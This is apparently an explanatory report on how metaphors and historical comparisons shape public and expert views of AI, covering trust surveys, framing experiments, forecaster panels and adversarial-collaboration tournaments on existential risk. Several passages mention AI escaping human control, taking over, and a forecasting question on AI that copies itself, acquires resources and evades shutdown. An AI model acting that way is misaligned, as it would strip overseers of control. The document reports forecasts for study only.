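The change in warmth may be smaller than the figure suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, a rise from 0.05 to 0.07, for example, would be a 40% increase but a small movement. Changes in particular categories are easier to interpret. More people compared AI with teachers, friends and assistants, and fewer compared it with computers and search engines.

Different groups also favoured different metaphors:

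- Women and non-binary people used metaphors that were more human but less warm and competent than men's. They mentioned robots and genies more often, while men more often mentioned teachers, search engines and computers. Women also trusted AI less.
- Non-white participants used metaphors that were more human, warm and competent than white participants' and trusted AI more. Genies and gods were more common among them, and search engines among white participants.
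- Older participants compared AI with a friend more often, and younger ones with a search engine, a mirror, an animal or a child. Older participants trusted AI more.

The metaphors were related to people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity, date and existing AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust and 10% of the variation in willingness to use it. Adding the metaphor categories and the scores for humanness, warmth and competence raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI with a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it much less.

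This doesn't show that metaphors create trust. Someone who already likes AI will probably choose a warm comparison for it, and Cheng and colleagues say their data can't establish causes. Participants also chose a metaphor just before answering questions about trust, which might have influenced their answers. Trust is also different from an estimate of risk, since a person can trust a chatbot's cooking advice and still think a later system might escape human control.

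### Where forecasters place AI among past technologies

No comparable survey records which metaphors experts use. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a review of recent studies, lists the difference between expert and public metaphors among its open questions. It also found no academic study devoted to AI safety metaphors such as "guardrails" and "alignment". Maas's catalogue of 55 descriptions shows which comparisons people use, but not how many experts accept each one.

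The closest thing to a count comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel includes more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also has about 60 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, and a large group from the general public.

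The panel placed AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Its upper levels are:

- Level 7, a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards.
- Level 8, a "technology of the century", such as electricity.
- Level 9, a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture or the printing press.
- Level 10, a "technology of the epoch", such as the rise of humans.

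Panellists estimated the probability that AI's impact by 2040 would reach each level, first in mid-2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
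| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' average is close to electricity, but the spread around it is wide. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10, which leaves about 30% for impacts smaller than electricity's. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same: 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. The shift is clearer in the level each person considered most likely. The share of experts who considered Level 8 the most likely rose from 38% to 53%, and among superforecasters Level 8 replaced Level 7 as the most common choice.

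The same survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

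Someone who held the median expert's views on both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2039 at

0.80 × 0.25 = 20%

Yet experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach Level 9 or 10 by 2040. Medians and averages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests some experts think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting the panel's definition of AGI.

The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. It also forecast results from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long those tasks take a human expert. In April 2026, the best system could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

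### Size and kind of impact

The scale uses the main historical comparisons for AI only to measure the size of its effect. Print ranks above electricity because, in the panel's examples, print had a larger effect on society. A forecaster who chooses Level 8 expects AI to matter as much as electricity, but may or may not expect it to spread slowly through factories and offices, or to remain under human control. Someone who thinks AI will work like print, by changing what people read and believe, might still choose Level 8 or even Level 7 because they expect a smaller effect than print had.

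Level 10 is even less informative about the kind of change a person expects. A person who expects AI to cure most diseases and end poverty could choose it, and so could a person who expects AI to wipe out humanity. The rise of humans was an enormous change that was good for humans but bad for mammoths. The 11% that experts give to Level 10 is therefore not their probability of an existential catastrophe, which other surveys measure directly.

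Other answers from the panel show why surveys should ask separately how large AI's impact will be and whether it will be positive. The public expected a smaller impact than the experts did, but was less hopeful about it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 42.0% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Most experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, but among the public, slightly more people expected AI to make them worse at this than better. About two thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

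Silver's scale supplied the panel's examples and their order, so the panel didn't choose its comparisons freely either. To learn how experts compare AI with the past, researchers would also have to ask them which past cases they used, what those cases share with AI, and what they would expect if the comparison were wrong.

### Experiments on descriptions of AI

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant experiment on whether a comparison changes views of AI risk. It tested whether people think differently about AI after reading descriptions that make it sound human. Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. The researchers had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

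Four groups read neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for viewers. For each subject, one group read a version that described the systems in human terms, and another read a version that did not. For example, the first version of the language model article said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

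The wording made little or no difference. The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including whether people thought humans could lose control of AI, who should take responsibility for its harms, and whether safety testing works. When they combined the results for the two subjects, the data favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including loss of control, and were inconclusive on the other. But for language models alone, the result for loss of control was inconclusive. Repeated exposure over months might also have effects that one reading session can't show.

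A fifth group of 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophic risks from AI and included a passage suggesting that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The strength of this evidence was measured with a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are if there was a change than if there was none. It was about 37 for confidence in safety testing and more than 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society.

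This shows that reading can change people's views of AI within an hour, but not that the nuclear comparison caused the change. The articles also contained many arguments and examples, and nobody read the same articles without the comparison. The evidence on whether the articles changed people's views about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that what a text says matters more than whether its language makes AI sound human.

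The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on communication, has tested explicit metaphors for AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. It bases this partly on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, who read a short message or none before answering questions. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read that AI echoes the interests of powerful people than among those who read no message. A simpler message about echoes that didn't mention power had no clear effect.

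These results are about AI, but they concern bias rather than catastrophe, and the mention of power could have influenced people more than the metaphor did. The messages with metaphors also made direct claims about AI's harms, so people may have responded to those claims. FrameWorks Institute tested 32 messages on several outcomes each, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. At that threshold, about five of every 100 comparisons with no real effect would still appear significant.

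FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups bear more directly on the dispute over whether AI is a tool or a new kind of mind. Some participants argued at first that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. According to FrameWorks, they seemed reassured when told that AI is a computer process without human awareness or consciousness, and they began to speak of it as a technology that people can control. This is suggestive, but the focus groups had only 36 participants, and it is unclear how much they were adapting to what the researchers had just told them.

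The reassurance also rests on a weak argument, because whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question from whether people can control it. A system with no experiences could still pursue a goal that nobody intended, and the case for comparing AI with a new species depends only on the question of control. The change in participants' views may show how a description affects people, but it gives no reason to think their new view was more accurate.

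Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to test a related worry, that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from its present harms. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digital technology, reports that people remained highly concerned about present problems such as job losses and discrimination even after reading dramatic warnings. The experiments varied the risks people read about and did not test the effect of comparing AI with different things.

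None of these experiments, and apparently no other published one, shows that comparing AI with print, electricity or a new species changes anyone's estimate of the risk. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving everyone the same facts about AI, adding one of the three comparisons at random, and asking participants to estimate the probability of several outcomes before and after reading it. By Steen and colleagues' calculation, a study with three groups would need nearly 1,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, and more if it also included a group that read no comparison. The result might not apply to forecasters who have argued about these comparisons for years, because they would already have heard all three.

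## How much the choice of comparison explains disagreement about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects in which forecasters with opposite views of AI risk spent months trying to persuade one another. If they disagree because they compare AI with different things, their arguments and changes of mind should show it. But the institute did not systematically ask them which past cases they had in mind, so the evidence is indirect.

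### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, including AI researchers, biologists and people who study existential risk in general. They forecast alone, then in teams, and later reviewed other teams' forecasts. The organisers gave prizes for well-explained forecasts. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the organisers rewarded people on those questions for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

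| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule recommends, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

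Some participants blamed the format, because the discussion covered 59 questions and left little time for AI. One participant recalled a teammate who thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. A superforecaster who took AI risk seriously found that many others saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They were using AI's own history as a reference class, and he could not get them to examine his reasons for disagreeing.

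Two other results suggest that comparisons for AI explain only part of the gap. Experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every cause of extinction the tournament covered, including nuclear weapons and biological risks, although the difference was largest for AI. Whether someone compares AI to print or to a new species can't explain why they are more worried about nuclear war. When superforecasters assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%, so most of their optimism did not depend on AGI arriving late.

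### Two months of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people, this time only on AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. (A version appeared in the journal Risk Analysis in 2025.) The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

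The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover of the world that left billions of people alive and productive would not count.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum. Every two weeks they also paired up for video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most attended sessions with AI risk experts.

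The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. They could have learned this without talking to the sceptics. One of them went from 60% to 30%, the largest change in the project.

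### Questions that could narrow the gap

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions about the near future whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions to answer in about ten minutes each, and allowed about an hour for each of four questions. The table shows median answers to five questions about events before 2030.

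| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: concerned | Chance it happens: sceptics | Risk by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Risk by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
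| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

The question in the top row did most to bring the two groups together. It asked whether METR or a similar organisation would find these abilities in the best AI models. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a sceptic they call Blake, who put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who put it at 22.9%:

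1. The gap between them is 22.7 percentage points.
2. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael goes up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so the gap widens to 30.3 points.
3. If they don't, Yael goes down to 19.4% and Blake stays near 0.2%, so the gap narrows to 19.2 points.
4. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake 15%. Averaging these on the odds scale gives 22.2%.

The expected gap is therefore

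0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is one point less than before. (The published reduction is 1.2 points, or about 5%, because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.) Blake hardly moves in either case. The two are likely to end up closer mainly because the abilities will probably not appear, which would reassure Yael.

Answering the question about AI safety researchers would probably push the groups further apart. If the researchers did not become less worried, the concerned group would become slightly more worried. Most sceptics would ignore the answer either way.

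Economic growth of 4% would not change the median forecast in either group. Participants disagreed about what it would mean if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, and four saw no effect. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

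The 5% figure applies to one question, so evidence as a whole could close more than 5% of the gap. The organisers did not ask how people would respond if several surprising things happened together. A very low forecast also limits how far someone can expect to raise it. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a 15% chance of raising it to 1%, because that alone would imply a risk of at least 0.15%. One sceptic noticed this problem in his own forecast. He thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his mind, almost certainly towards more worry, so he concluded his forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

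People may also be bad at predicting how events will change their forecasts. The concerned group mostly expected new policies to make little difference, but three of them became less worried because of the political response to GPT-4. The group also estimated how high they would put the risk if AI killed people in two separate incidents, the later one worse. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after about an hour, which was below their original forecast.

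### What the participants said about precedent

Many of the arguments were about which side had the burden of proof. Teshi, a concerned participant, thought the sceptics assumed success by default. The sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied the probabilities, while the concerned participants did the same with what would have to go right for humanity to survive.

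Suppose, with invented figures, that each list has four items with a probability of 50%. The sceptic gets

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6%

for extinction, and the concerned person gets 6% for survival, or 94% for extinction. These answers can't both be right. Multiplying is only valid if every item on the list is necessary, and each probability must assume that the earlier items have already happened. The sceptic's answer is too low if AI could cause extinction by some other route, and the concerned person's answer is too high if humanity could survive in some other way.

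One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that people concerned about AI risk relied on long theoretical arguments because they bore the burden of proof. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with the past has to explain why it will come. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

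Blake drew base rates from earlier predictions of disaster, such as fears about overpopulation, Halley's comet and the Y2K computer bug. Many people had found each prediction well reasoned, but the disaster did not happen. Like a list of foolish panics, this class is flawed because it leaves out warnings that proved right. Wesley, a concerned participant, thought reference classes were less useful for AI than for most forecasts. He added that different classes lead to different starting points, which should make people doubt any very confident starting point. This argument counts against the lowest forecasts more than it supports any particular high one.

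Participants compared AI with print when they argued about the pace of change. Kim, a sceptic, pointed out that earlier technologies also helped to improve themselves without causing explosive change. Books spread knowledge that made it easier to print more books, trucks carry truck parts, and computer chips help engineers design better chips. Kim also doubted that AIs that matched human researchers would speed up progress much if they cost as much as people, since companies could already hire far more researchers and chose not to.

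Drawing on Hanson's work, a participant called Xander replied that the main limit on economic growth is the number of people inventing things, and that AI systems that do research could remove this limit, although books and trucks did not. Another sceptic, Dean, answered that building the data centres for these systems would still take years and that the supply of chips is limited. By this point they were arguing about causes and using print only as an example.

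Sceptics also compared AI with a new species. Claire noted that people mostly leave ants alone, and Blake asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach. Pascal, a concerned participant, then asked whether it would matter if AI could kill everyone with less than 0.1% of its resources. Claire and another sceptic, Flint, thought it might. They had accepted the comparison with species and still expected people to survive, so their disagreement with Pascal was about how much effort extinction would take.

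### What the researchers inferred

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely, while the concerned started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. This is close to the contrast between comparing AI to print and comparing it to a new species. The conclusion is the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote and said. They describe it as a set of observations, not a detailed analysis, and say they do not know why the groups reason differently.

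The reasons people gave for changing their forecasts are more direct evidence. Only two of the 22 clearly cited a past class of events:

- A concerned participant went from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than he or she had thought.
- A sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a "Thucydides trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace an established one.

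The comparison mattered in both cases, but neither change came close to closing the gap. The concerned participant corrected an overly bleak view of the class that worried people rely on most, yet still gave an estimate about 150 times the median sceptic's. Giving the new-species class a weight of less than 2% can reproduce the sceptics' 0.12%, but this doesn't show that any sceptic reasoned that way.

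In a better test, researchers would assign people reference classes at random, or at least ask them to write down their classes before they forecast. Otherwise, someone may reach a low forecast for other reasons and then find slow technological change a natural comparison.

### Other explanations for the gap

Ignorance of each other's arguments is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement between the two groups. After many hours of reading and discussion, both could summarise the other side's main points well. However, when the sceptics listed the concerned group's best arguments, they left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right. They may have understood the individual arguments without seeing how the concerned assigned the burden of proof.

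People on each side deferred more to those who already agreed with them. The most informative question about the years before 2030 was, for the concerned, whether AI safety researchers would become less worried and, for the sceptics, whether superforecasters would become more worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about safety researchers said the outcome would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treated a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means that two groups who trust different people can keep disagreeing about the same evidence. A few participants did defer to the others in the project, including one sceptic who doubled a forecast because most people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds.

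The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% is not a fair measure of how experts and superforecasters differ. In the tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Even that may exaggerate the difference, since people often enter AI safety because they are already worried. A reader of the tournament's report pointed out that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. These selection effects may explain why the two groups contain such different people, but not why those people hold their views.

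Participants disagreed partly about how bad the outcome would be and when it would come. At one participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider range of severe outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or very low well-being in most countries.

| At least one severe outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
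| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

These figures are medians, so the columns need not add up to 100%. On the narrower question, the concerned group's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. For any severe outcome before 2100, it was less than five times as high, but the gap in percentage points was wider, at about 27 points compared with about 20. The gap narrowed to 10 points only when the forecasts covered a thousand years.

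The choice of comparison most plausibly matters for timing. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probabilities were 88% for the concerned and 90% for the sceptics). But the concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Sceptics defended the later date with precedents, such as the years self-driving cars have needed to handle rare situations and the survival of old technologies alongside new ones. Someone who compares AI to a species instead of a technology has less reason to expect centuries of delay once AI is more capable than people. But the sceptics also had other reasons to expect delay, including the difficulty of building capable robots and the possibility that people would decide not to use powerful AI.

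### How the near-term AI forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

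| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

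Superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and experts in 2030. Both groups were too cautious, especially the superforecasters, who knew less about AI. Anyone who judged AI's prospects in 2022 from decades of slow progress and broken promises would also have been too cautious. The results count against using AI's long history, or the usual slow pace of technological change, as a base rate for how fast AI's abilities will improve.

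Past data can still be useful in forecasting, despite the four AI results. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends, or even one that assumed nothing would change. These programs did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. For AI, the choice of period matters a great deal, because someone who extended the rapid gains of the previous few years would have expected much more progress than someone who averaged over fifty years. Because a model that improves at one kind of test tends to improve at others, the four results are better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

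The experts forecast AI better, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both expected too much of climate technology, the experts more so. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' better record on AI could therefore come from expecting every technology to advance quickly.

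The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100. The most accurate participants were not reliably more or less worried than the rest.

Faster progress weakens one of the sceptics' arguments, that 2100 is too soon for AI to become dangerous. But a forecast of extinction also depends on what AI systems will try to do, whether people can stop them, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. A score on a mathematics test is little help in judging any of these. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 20% chance that AI would be solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave it 10%. Yet if that happened, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk would still be 0.12%, and the concerned group's would be 20%.
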